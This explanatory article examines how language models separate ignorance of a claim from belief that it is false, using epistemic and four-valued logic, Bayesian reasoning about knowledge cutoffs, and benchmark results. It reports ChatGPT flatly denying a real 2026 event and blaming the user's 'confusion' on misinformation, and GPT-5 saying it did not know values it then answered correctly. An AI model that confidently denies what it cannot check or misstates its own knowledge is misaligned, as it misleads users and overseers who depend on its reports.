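# How language models distinguish not knowing a claim from knowing it is false

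## What separates not knowing a claim from knowing it is false?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. People use these programs to answer factual questions. When a question raises a claim, the model's training may support the claim, count against it, or provide too little information to judge it. In the third case, the accurate answer is "I don't know", but models often answer "no" or guess. Researchers study this problem using logic and probability, which define the difference between not knowing a claim and denying it, and experiments that examine models' answers and internal workings.

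On 3 January 2026, United States forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes the reply from OpenAI's ChatGPT: "That didn't happen." ChatGPT also denied both an invasion and a capture. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, rejected the premise of the question and suggested that the user had picked up misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

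The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, meaning its training data contained little or nothing from after that date. CJR blames the failure on the system's inconsistent use of web search rather than on the cutoff. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days. Marcus, who tried the question a couple of hours after Wired, thinks OpenAI had already patched that particular problem.

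Both accounts explain why ChatGPT lacked the news at first, but not why it answered "no". A chatbot without the news could have correctly replied that it had no information about such an event, that none had taken place before its training data ended, and that it would now search.

### Three states, and where the negation goes

In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, p stands for a claim, ¬p for its negation ("p is false") and Kp for "the agent knows that p". Moving the negation sign changes "the agent does not know p" (¬Kp) into "the agent knows that p is false" (K¬p).

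An agent who knows that p is false (K¬p) does not know p (¬Kp), because only true claims can be known and p and ¬p cannot both be true. But not knowing p does not imply knowing that p is false. If a coin is under a cup and p is "the coin shows heads", an agent who has not looked must allow for both heads and tails. The agent knows p only if p holds in every situation the agent allows for, and knows ¬p only if p holds in none of them. Since p holds in one of the two, ¬Kp is true and K¬p is false. ¬Kp is the weaker statement because it is compatible with p being true.

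Models can be confidently wrong, so belief, written B, is often the handier notion: it does not require truth. For a language model the word is shorthand for what the model's training leads it to treat as true. An agent whose beliefs do not contradict one another is in exactly one of these states:

- Bp: the agent believes p.
- B¬p: the agent believes that p is false.
- ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p: the agent believes neither.

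A claim is unknown to a model when the model has too little support for it either way, regardless of whether the claim is true. For a model with training data from 2024 and no search, the true claim that Maduro was captured and a false claim about a coup in the same week would both be unknown.

Everyday English makes the two states easy to confuse. "I don't think it happened" literally reports a lack of belief (¬Bp), but most listeners hear a belief that it didn't happen (B¬p). Leaving out a date can cause similar confusion. "The capture had not happened by September 2024" and "the capture has not happened" are different claims, and a model may have excellent support for the first and none for the second. Perplexity's reply mixed dated and undated claims. It stated that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", but the sentence before stated, without a date, that there had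 been no invasion. CJR calls the reply technically accurate because of the date, and criticises it for implying that someone had misled the user. Calling it accurate is too generous, because the undated sentence was false.

### Closed and open worlds

Database designers faced the same problem long before language models existed. An airline's route table lists the pairs of cities that a direct flight connects. If the table has no entry from Oslo to Lima, the booking system reports that there is no direct flight. This relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any basic fact as false if the record neither contains nor implies it. The assumption saves a lot of storage. An airline that serves 200 airports could fly 39,800 routes, counting each direction separately. If it flies 1,000 of them, its table can omit 38,800 entries of the form "no flight from here to there".

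Under the open-world assumption, the same gap means only that the record does not settle the matter, so the system should answer "unknown". A hospital should read a new patient's file this way, because if the file lists no penicillin allergy, the patient may have none or nobody may have asked.

Which of the two assumptions fits depends on whether the record is complete. The airline sets its own routes, so its table lists all of them, but the hospital's record may have gaps. A record can also be complete for one subject or period but not another. A sports almanac printed in 2024 may list every Olympic champion up to that year, but it cannot list any from 2028. Even with a good record, a closed-world conclusion is provisional, because one new entry can overturn it. The closed-world assumption fails altogether when a record contains an "or" statement without settling which part is true. If a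 record's only entry about a key is "Ana or Ben has the key", it implies neither that Ana has it nor that Ben does. The assumption then treats both claims as false, which contradicts the entry.

ChatGPT's denial had the form of a closed-world inference from a record that ended about fifteen months before the event. But the program may have produced the denial another way, by reproducing the familiar style of articles that debunk rumours. Consistent with this, its reply went on to attribute the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

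### Belnap's four values

Ordinary logic has only two truth values, true and false, and logicians have proposed several ways to add "unknown". Giovanni Panti explains in *Multi-valued Logics* that the third value in Stephen Kleene's logic means "indeterminate", in the sense that a computation that never halts has no determinate output. Under Kleene's "strong" rules, a compound claim can have a definite value even when one of its parts does not. For example, "p or q" is true whenever q is true, whatever the state of p. But a single middle value doesn't distinguish having no evidence about a claim from having evidence on both sides, and these situations call for different answers.

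Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic separates not knowing a claim from knowing it is false. Panti describes its intended use: a computer collects facts from several informants who are generally reliable but sometimes wrong. Each value records what the informants have told the computer about a basic claim: that it is true, that it is false, both, or nothing. The claim may in fact be true or false whichever value it has. Běhounek, Daňková and Dvořák (2023), in *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics*, write each value as a pair of numbers, one for whether the claim counts as true and one for whether it counts as false. The logic evaluates the two numbers independently.

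| Value | Pair | What informants have reported | Fitting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | ⟨1, 0⟩ | Someone affirmed the claim | Yes |
| False | ⟨0, 1⟩ | Someone denied it | No |
| Neither | ⟨0, 0⟩ | Nobody mentioned it | I don't know |
| Both | ⟨1, 1⟩ | Someone affirmed it and someone denied it | The sources conflict |

In this notation the closed-world assumption is a single operation: it rewrites every ⟨0, 0⟩ as ⟨0, 1⟩.

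Negation swaps the two numbers. The negation of a true claim, ⟨1, 0⟩, is false, ⟨0, 1⟩, while the negation of ⟨0, 0⟩ is again ⟨0, 0⟩, because a computer with no information about p also has none about not-p. This gives a simple test for any system that answers questions, which is to ask whether Maduro was captured on 3 January 2026 and then whether he was still free the next day. If the system has no record of either, and it denies whatever it has no record of, it will answer "no" to both and contradict itself. A system that tracks which claims it lacks information about will answer "I don't know" to both.

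For "p and q", the logic takes the smaller of the two truth numbers and the larger of the two falsity numbers. Joining an unknown claim to a false one gives ⟨0, 1⟩, so an agent can reject "Maduro was captured and Caracas is in Peru" without knowing whether Maduro was captured.

The values can also be ordered by how much information they contain, with "neither" at the bottom, "true" and "false" level in the middle, and "both" at the top. New reports can only move a claim upward. Someone who woke on 3 January knowing nothing was at ⟨0, 0⟩, moved to ⟨1, 0⟩ on reading the first news report, and would have moved to ⟨1, 1⟩ by adding ChatGPT's denial as a second report. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Belnap's logic does not allow that inference, so a computer with one conflicting entry can still reason about everything else.

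In Belnap's logic, if p is unknown, then "p or not-p" is also unknown, even though one of the two must hold. Epistemic logic avoids this problem, since K(p ∨ ¬p) can be true while Kp and K¬p are both false. Belnap's values are a good way to keep track of reports, but they don't adequately model everything a reasoner can work out from those reports.

Evidence usually comes in degrees, which the pair can also represent. Běhounek and colleagues let both numbers take any value from 0 to 1. The pair ⟨0.2, 0.1⟩ leaves a claim largely undetermined, while ⟨0.9, 0.8⟩ marks a partial contradiction because its numbers add up to more than 1. Two-sided support is a graded pair of this kind, with one value for how well an agent can verify a claim and another for how well it can refute it. Researchers have since had language models supply both values.

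### When silence is evidence

In most real cases, a claim's absence from a record is some evidence that the claim is false, which falls between the closed-world assumption, where absence is proof, and the open-world assumption, where it is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight the absence deserves.

Let E be the claim that an event happened, and let π be its probability before anyone checks the record. Let r be the chance that the record contains a report if the event happened, and f the chance that it contains a false report if the event did not happen. Then the probability of the event, given that the record is silent, is

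P(E | silence) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose π = 0.5 and f = 0.01. If r, the chance that a true event would have been reported, is 0.95, then the probability that the event happened and went unreported is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The probability that it didn't happen and there was no report is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. Silence therefore lowers the probability of the event from 0.5 to 0.025/0.520, or about 0.05. If r is only 0.05, the two figures are 0.475 and 0.495, and the probability falls only to about 0.49. The same silence is stronger evidence against the event in the first case because a true event would probably have been reported.

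Even with r at 5%, a positive report raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.05/0.06, about 0.83, because a true claim is five times as likely to be reported as a false one. A patchy record can therefore be good evidence for the claims it contains, even though a claim's absence from it is little evidence that the claim is false.

The reporting rate depends on how prominent an event is. Newspapers everywhere cover the capture of a president, while few people write about a vote in a village council. If someone had asked in 2024 whether foreign troops had seized the president of Venezuela in 2019, the lack of any report in a large collection of text would have justified a flat "no". The lack of any report of a village council vote would be almost no evidence that the vote didn't happen.

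A language model retains only some of what its training data contain, which lowers r further. If the data would cover an event that happened with probability 0.95, and the model would retain a covered event with probability 0.6, the effective r is 0.57. Failing to recall the event then lowers its probability from 0.5 only to about 0.30. So a model's failure to recall an event is weaker evidence against it than the event's absence from the training data would be.

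### Silence after the cutoff

A language model's built-in knowledge ends at a particular date because of how developers train it. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text. Later, the developer trains it on example conversations and rewards preferred answers. The weights then stay fixed until the next round of training. Anything the model can recall without outside help comes from these weights, which contain no list of dated entries and no list of the subjects that the text covered completely.

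For an event after the cutoff, r is practically zero because nobody can write a news report of an event before it happens. The training text would lack a report whether or not the event was going to occur. With r and f both at zero, the formula returns π unchanged. ChatGPT's training data from 2024 contained no report of Maduro's capture and would have contained none either way, so the missing report was no reason for the model to lower the probability.

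The boundary is less sharp than a single date suggests. People keep writing about an event for years, so events from the last weeks before the cutoff have left few traces in the training data, and r rises gradually for earlier events. Developers do not always know or state where the boundary lies. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates it by testing a model's knowledge of recent events. It also warns that a model may mix outdated information into its reasoning about the present, which is harder to notice than a missing fact.

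ChatGPT had some reason to doubt the capture. Armies rarely capture foreign presidents, so π was small, and a rare event remains improbable when the record is uninformative. But the question was also evidence, because people ask about the capture of a president far more often when one has taken place. Suppose, for illustration, that π was one in a thousand and that such a question was 200 times likelier if the event had happened. The probability then rises to about 0.17. At that probability, an agent may say that the event would surprise it, but it has no grounds for saying "That didn't happen".

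Claims that something has stayed the same are different, because old data are evidence for them. A model that knows Maduro was president in September 2024 has some reason to think he still was in January 2026, though that reason weakens as time passes. If a president in his position had a 10% chance of losing office each year, the probability that he was still in office after fifteen months would be about 0.88. To make that estimate, a model needs both today's date and its own cutoff.

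Anthropic gives Claude both its cutoff date and the current date in the system prompts of its consumer apps, which are published standing instructions that come before every conversation. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 states a cutoff of June 2026 and has a slot for the current date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) adds that for events after the cutoff, Claude "often can't know either way and says so". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), written for a model with a May cutoff, asks Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check by searching.

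The Opus 5 prompt also handles one exception, Anthropic's suspension of access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Opus 5 could not have learned of this from its training data, so the prompt includes a notice of the suspension and an instruction not to deny it. In Belnap's terms, this notice from a single informant moves the claim from ⟨0, 0⟩ to ⟨1, 0⟩. These prompts are evidence of what a developer wants, and the fact that Anthropic spells the behaviour out suggests that it does not rely on training alone to produce it.

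### What a single probability hides

A single number, with 1 for "true", 0 for "false" and 0.5 for "don't know", is not enough to describe how a model judges a claim, because 0.5 has more than one meaning.

A probability alone does not show how much evidence it is based on. For example, one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed, so every possible bias is treated as equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. If each coin then lands heads in nine of ten tosses, the probability stays at 0.50 for the tested coin but rises to 0.83 for the untested one.

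A score of 0.5 for a single claim is ambiguous in the same way. On the morning of 3 January, a reader with one newspaper reporting the capture and an official statement denying it might have settled on 0.5, and so might a sailor who had been out of contact for a month and knew only that somebody had offered an even bet on it. The reader should report a conflict and ask which source is more reliable, while the sailor should look for news. Two-sided support distinguishes the two cases, giving ⟨0.9, 0.9⟩ for the reader and ⟨0, 0⟩ for the sailor. Combining the pair into one score loses the difference. If a is the support for a claim and b the support against it, the natural formula (1 + a − b)/2 correctly gives 1 for ⟨1, 0⟩ and 0 for ⟨0, 1⟩, but it gives 0.5 for both the reader and the sailor.

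Low probabilities can also mislead. A model that assigns a claim a probability of 0.01 may have evidence against that particular claim, or may only have learned that claims of that kind are rarely true. Similarly, a person who hasn't seen the winning lottery number can be almost certain that a ticket with one chance in a million lost, but only someone who has seen the number can report that it did.

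### Inside the model

Researchers can look for the difference between ignorance and denial in a model's answers or in its internal computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and the model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute the probabilities of the next token. Researchers can record these vectors while a model processes a claim and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the claim's truth from them. The hidden states might contain usable information about the model's ignorance even when it answers "no".

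Researchers use "abstention" to mean declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, as distinct from declining a harmful request. A model that abstained on every question would never be wrong, but it would be useless, so a fair test also counts over-abstention, which is declining a question the model would have answered correctly. The opposite failure is confabulation, in which the model lacks the fact but gives a fluent, confident and wrong answer. A confabulation can take the form of a denial, as ChatGPT's account of the events in Caracas did.

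## Asked from memory, do models answer "unknown" or "false"?

MetaMedQA is a set of 1,373 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each has six options: four medical answers, "None of the above", and "I don't know or cannot answer". A model that has no basis for choosing a medical answer can therefore reject all four or select "I don't know". In September 2026, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested two models on these questions: GPT-6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to options the user supplies.

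GPT-6 Sol, at medium reasoning effort, was right on 94.6% of the 1,096 questions that had a correct medical answer. It chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was correct. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 8.6% of the 162 questions where the answer key has that option. Jev's figures were 86.5%, 53.9% and 10.5%.

When GPT-6 Sol should have answered "I don't know", its main error was to guess a medical answer. On those 162 questions it chose a medical answer 118 times, "None of the above" 30 times and "I don't know" 14 times. Neither model confused the two non-answers in the other direction, by choosing "I don't know" when "None of the above" was correct.

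### An organ that does not exist

Of the 162 questions, 100 are about a made-up organ. The models' answers to them split as follows:

| Model | A medical answer | "None of the above" | "I don't know or cannot answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 40 | 56 | 4 |

Nearly all the denials came from these questions. On the other 62, GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning chose "None of the above" twice and a medical answer 55 times. Some of those 62 are malformed, for instance because they refer to media that the test doesn't include, but a doctor might still guess the intended answer from the rest of the text. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used the published answer key without having clinicians check it.

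The key accepts only "I don't know or cannot answer" for the made-up organ, which is too strict. Human anatomy is close to a complete record, so a model that finds no trace of an organ has good grounds for concluding that there is no such organ. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 that an organ in an exam question is real, because nearly all of them are. Suppose also that its training would have left a trace of 999 real organs in 1,000 and of no made-up ones. Finding no trace then lowers the probability to 0.0009/0.1009, or less than 1%. If the organ doesn't exist, it secretes no hormone and causes no disease, and a model can correctly reject four options that each attribute something to it. (An option with a "not" in it would be awkward, since an organ that doesn't exist indeed does not secrete insulin.)

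The last option also combines two different replies. "I don't know" describes the model's own knowledge, while "cannot answer" would suit someone who knows that the organ is fictional. Choosing this option therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised its own ignorance or recognised that the organ is fictional.

If both non-answers count as correct for the made-up organ, GPT-6 Sol scores 60 out of 100 without reasoning and 37 with medium reasoning, while Jev scores 48. The highest score comes from the setting where the model admitted ignorance least often. Reasoning made GPT-6 Sol worse by moving its answers from "none" to specific medical claims, which are wrong whichever non-answer the key accepts, because the organ does not exist. Each model ran only once in each setting, but a difference of 23 questions in 100 is unlikely to be due to chance.

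Neither model was warned that some questions might be unanswerable. The instruction was to choose the correct answer, and in a real exam "None of the above" is sometimes correct while "I don't know" never earns a mark. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier test by Maxime Griot and colleagues, who created MetaMedQA. In that test GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the relevant questions under the ordinary prompt and for 44.4% to 51.8% under prompts that warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Part of the low score therefore reflects what a model infers about the task rather than what it can recognise. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not test GPT-6 Sol with such a warning, so it is unknown how large that part is for current models.

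The same two models also avoided the middle answer on PubMedQA, which asks 500 research questions with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as options. Here the models do get a text to work from, the abstract of a medical paper without its conclusions. Jev correctly answered 85.1% of the "yes" cases and 84.0% of the "no" cases, but only 15 of the 55 "maybe" cases (27.3%). GPT-6 Sol got 25.5% of the "maybe" cases right. The test describes "maybe" to the models as evidence that is "inconclusive or mixed", which merges two of Belnap's values, neither and both. The low scores on "maybe" therefore show that the models tend to give definite answers, but not whether they missed a lack of evidence or a conflict in it.

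### When "unknown" is the easy answer

Models have been able to use the label "unknown" correctly for some time, at least on easy material. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether short statements were true, false or unknown, and took each model's most frequent reply out of seven. GPT-4 labelled all 110 uncheckable statements "unknown", all 30 true statements "true" and 28 of 30 false statements "false". The weakest models, ChatGPT and Gemini, labelled about 90% of the uncheckable statements correctly.

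But the uncheckable statements were of the form "her boss has two pets", where nothing identifies the woman or her boss, so it is clear from the wording alone that the statement cannot be judged. A question about a made-up organ reads like any other exam question, and the model has to notice that it has no information about the organ. The 2024 result shows that the models understood the word "unknown", but not whether they could apply it to gaps in their own knowledge.

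KaBLE, another benchmark from that year, offered the right options but did not score them separately. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) gave it to fifteen models. It includes the question "Is it true that p?" with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable", and for a false statement, both of the last two count as correct. A model that knows QR codes were not invented in the UK therefore gets the same mark as one that has no idea. Suzgun and colleagues made the false statements by altering true ones, and they describe the altered statements as incorrect or ungrounded, so accepting both answers was reasonable for their purpose. They were mainly interested in whether a model can report a user's belief that it does not share. When a user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o relied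 on its outdated knowledge instead of confirming that they did.

### Where knowledge ends and where claims to it end

A model's knowledge should end around a particular date, so researchers can use dates to compare what it knows with what it reports knowing. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using a benchmark called FinDendro. They were motivated by a problem in finance, where analysts test models by having them "predict" past prices. The test is invalid if the model has already learned those prices, and some analysts check for this simply by asking the model.

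FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The model is first asked to pick the right value from four candidates, or three for interest-rate decisions. A separate prompt lists every candidate twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". Qian and colleagues measure accuracy on only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out the numerical ones that a model could get right by repeating last month's figure. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 27% on these facts.

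They place the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint between guessing and its own level for 2015 to 2020. The end of its claims is the last quarter in which it claims to know at least half as often as in those years. For GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, both fall in the third quarter of 2024, which is also OpenAI's stated cutoff. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, drops to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, but the model goes on claiming to know the values until the first quarter of 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023.

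| Model | Quarters between the end of knowledge and the end of claims | "I do not know" before knowledge ends | Accuracy on those facts | "I do not know" after knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 46% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 60% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 22% | 31% | 78% |

The one-quarter gap for GPT-4o depends on the thresholds and becomes six quarters under a looser rule. But the last column leaves little doubt that three of the four models admit ignorance of almost everything that happened after their knowledge ends. This is much better than the results on MetaMedQA, probably in part because the prompt put "I do not know" beside every value and also let the model guess. The prompt offered no way to deny that something had happened, so the test cannot show whether the models would have done that instead of admitting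 ignorance.

GPT-5 had the opposite problem with facts from before its knowledge cutoff. It said it did not know 46% of them, but then picked the right value for 75% of those. It may have guessed some of these by following a trend, but it got only 33% right on facts from after the cutoff, where it had only trends to go on. If guessing from trends is also right 33% of the time before the cutoff, GPT-5 must have had real information about roughly 63% of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, but guessed $55.51, which was exactly right.

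Some of these disclaimers may still be true, because picking a price out of four is easier than recalling it, and a model may have enough information to favour one option without being sure of it. When GPT-5 did claim to know a value, it was right 95% of the time, which fits a strict standard for "know". Share prices were the most extreme case, where it picked the right one 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5%. Treating GPT-5's "I do not know" as proof that it lacks the fact will often be a mistake.

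A change of wording can also make a model say it does not know something without changing what it knows. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict past values, first without a date and then with an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the month before. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Its disclaimers under the second prompt reflect the role the instruction gave it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 37% to 46%, also with no real change in accuracy.

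### News from after the cutoff

*LLMLagBench* lets models answer in their own words. Its 1,713 questions come from news reports of 2021 to 2025, and its prompt tells the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. The benchmark checks for sudden drops in a model's accuracy over time and then counts the refusals after the last drop. Among models with such a drop, the refusal rate ranged from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of these questions, xAI's Grok 4 refused 77%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b refused 32%. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

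The prompt cannot account for that range, because it gave every model the same explicit permission to say "I don't know". Larger models within a family seem to refuse more often, as Gemma 3 27B refused 46% of the questions and the 4B version refused 13%. Later training also matters. One Mistral model refused almost all of the 252 questions about events after its cutoff and attempted only 15, all of which it got wrong. A Polish model made by training that Mistral model further earned top marks on 20 of the 252. *LLMLagBench* attributes those marks to lucky guesses and grading errors.

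A high refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows where its knowledge ends. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, the period where it did best, and some of those may have been questions it could have answered. Models are also poor at reporting their own cutoff dates. OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, and the benchmark detects a drop in September 2023, but the model gave September 2021. A model that has its cutoff wrong will misjudge when having no record of an event is evidence that the event didn't happen.

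The benchmark records refusals and the quality of answers but does not count denials separately. For example, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died may reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", although he died on 21 March 2025. *LLMLagBench* calls such a reply reasonable given the training data, and warns that the language model it uses as a grader might give it a high score. Like ChatGPT's denial about Maduro, the reply uses old evidence to make a claim about a time that the evidence does not cover.

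### Restraint across kinds of ignorance

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions, 750 on each of four subjects: invented people, places, organisations, concepts and works; events after the models' cutoffs; obscure but true facts; and short documents with the requested value blacked out. They ran 14 models without search or reasoning and classified each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, a confident correct answer or a confident wrong one.

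The share of replies that were abstentions or hedges ran from 27.5% for GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to 86.1% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Newer models were not always restrained: GPT-5.4-mini held back on only 28.0%. Şenol and colleagues combine this share with two others into a score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient:

EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of confident errors + 0.25 × calibration.

Calibration here means the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on the questions it answered. The weights reflect the researchers' own judgement of how serious each failure is. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. The newer model scored higher in all four pairs of models from the same family, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

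Scores varied most on questions about invented entities, from 0.11 to 0.93. Models that did well on these also did well on events after the cutoff (a correlation of 0.95 across models), so both kinds of question may depend on the same ability or only on general caution. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it has no matching questions about real people or events before the cutoff. A model that abstained on every invented name might also have abstained on real ones. The obscure true facts are not a good substitute for such questions because they were meant to be hard, although the models still answered 23.6% of them confidently and correctly.

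The absolute scores also need caution, because the program that sorted the replies by fixed rules understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on a sample of 560 that two people also sorted by hand. The program distinguished restrained replies from plain answers better than it distinguished abstentions from hedges.

### "No such person" or "no record of such a person"

A good reply to a question about an invented entity can say either that the entity does not exist or that the model has no information about it. The four categories used by Şenol and colleagues have no place for the first reply. Şenol and colleagues rule out a confident correct answer for invented entities by design, so a flat and true denial that an institute exists must count as restraint or as an error. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is more lenient but does not separate the two replies either, since for questions with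 a false premise it counts both a refusal to answer and a correction such as "Leopards don't have wings" as abstention. MetaMedQA comes closest to separating them, but its last option covers both ignorance and unanswerability.

The better reply also depends on how researchers invent their entities. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the real name in a factual question with one from a fictional universe and leaves the other words unchanged. The same question can then test different things in different models, because a model that has learned that the name is fictional can deny that the entity exists, while one that has not encountered the name in training can only report that it has no record of it.

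*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) separates entities a model knows to be unreal from those it doesn't know. Its list has 50 real entities, 49 fictional ones such as Sherlock Holmes, and 47 made-up ones such as "Simven Trellock", whose names returned no match in a web search. But the study measures how real a model takes each entity to be on a single scale from 0 to 1, and requires both fictional and made-up entities to score below 0.5, so a low score for Trellock could mean disbelief or a guess based on an unfamiliar name. The study excluded five entities that the model had misjudged, including four made-up ones that it had treated as real despite never having encountered them.

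A web search can show that a name is rare, but not that it was absent from a model's training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checks the training data directly. It uses Pythia, a family of models trained only on a public collection of text called the Pile, and counts how often names appear there. Depending on the type of fact, the median real entity appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main part of the Pile, and the median invented one between 0 and 2 times. This is the most direct evidence that a model lacks information about a name, although the check covers only a sample and a few invented names occur in the text.

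*PhantomBench* (2026) invents terms and named entities by recombining words and word parts from real ones, then discards any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. This filter relies on a closed-world assumption, that anything absent from the collection does not exist. The assumption works for an invented chemical element but not for an invented poet from a small village, since a real poet with that name could easily have left no trace online. A model that answers "There is no such poet" therefore claims more than its evidence supports, even when the poet is invented.

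## Given a text or a premise, do models tell a missing fact from a false one?

When a model answers from memory, researchers can only estimate what it knows. If they supply a text and ask the model to judge a claim by that text alone, they can check which facts the text contains. Suppose the text is "The Larsen Museum opened in 1998. Its only entrance is on Mill Street." The text supports the claim that the museum opened in the 1990s and refutes the claim that it opened in 2005. It neither supports nor refutes the claim that the museum charges for entry. That verdict describes only what the text contains, since the museum may well charge.

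Three research fields have built these verdicts into their tasks under different names:

| Field | The text establishes the claim | The text rules it out | The text settles neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
| Textual inference | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Logical reasoning | True | False | Unknown |

FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking benchmark that draws on Wikipedia, uses the labels in the first row. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that "not enough information" describes a claim and its evidence together, because better evidence can change the label without any change to the claim.

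In Zheng, Zhao and colleagues' *QMFOL* (2026), a conclusion C is True if the premises P entail it (P ⊨ C), meaning that C holds in every situation where P does. It is False if they entail its negation (P ⊨ ¬C), and Unknown if they entail neither. Negating C swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged, as in Belnap's logic. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes a genuine Unknown from a merely cautious one, where a model answers "Unknown" although the premises entail C or its negation.

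An older set of logic puzzles, ProofWriter, has two labelling schemes. One labels unstated facts False (the closed-world assumption), and the other labels them Unknown. A model that answers "False" about an unstated fact may therefore have reasoned correctly under the wrong scheme, unless the prompt specifies which one applies.

### Which label models get wrong

Zheng and colleagues tested eight models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 2,880 logic puzzles. The models did better on True conclusions than on False or Unknown ones. In some Unknown puzzles, the premises imply "A or B" without settling which, and the model has to judge A. In others, the premises are "if A, then B" and B, from which A does not follow. Both kinds mention A, so a model can't identify them as Unknown by checking whether A is missing from the text.

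Fact-checking systems underuse the label "not enough information" in some tests and overuse it in others. The AVeriTeC benchmark adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence, so its labels match Belnap's four values. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) scores each label from 0 to 1. One system, which combines keyword search with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 0.82 on refuted claims and 0.71 on supported ones, but only 0.20 on "not enough information" and 0 on conflicting evidence. Random guessing scored 0.13 and 0.14 on the last two. On informal and scientific claims, language models' main error was answering "not enough information" too often. However, the study attributes most failures to annotation problems, so some of these errors may be disagreements about the correct label.

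The way a system combines scores can also erase the third label. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a small textual-inference model on 1,025 medical claims that had too little evidence. The system labelled 447 of them "Support" and 531 "Contradict", and got only 5% right. For one claim, the model put 97% of its probability on "neutral", but the step that turned probabilities into a verdict compared only entailment with contradiction, ignoring how little support either had. Entailment had slightly more than half of the remaining 3%, so the verdict was "Support". Three larger language models, which gave a verdict directly, all labelled that claim correctly.

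Training can teach a model the wrong meaning of "not enough information". Qiu and colleagues trained small fact-checking models on examples where the evidence for that label was just a blank marker. The models learned to recognise the marker, so they scored perfectly on blank evidence but never chose the label when the evidence was on topic but insufficient. On 54 such cases that two people had checked, their main error was to call the claim supported.

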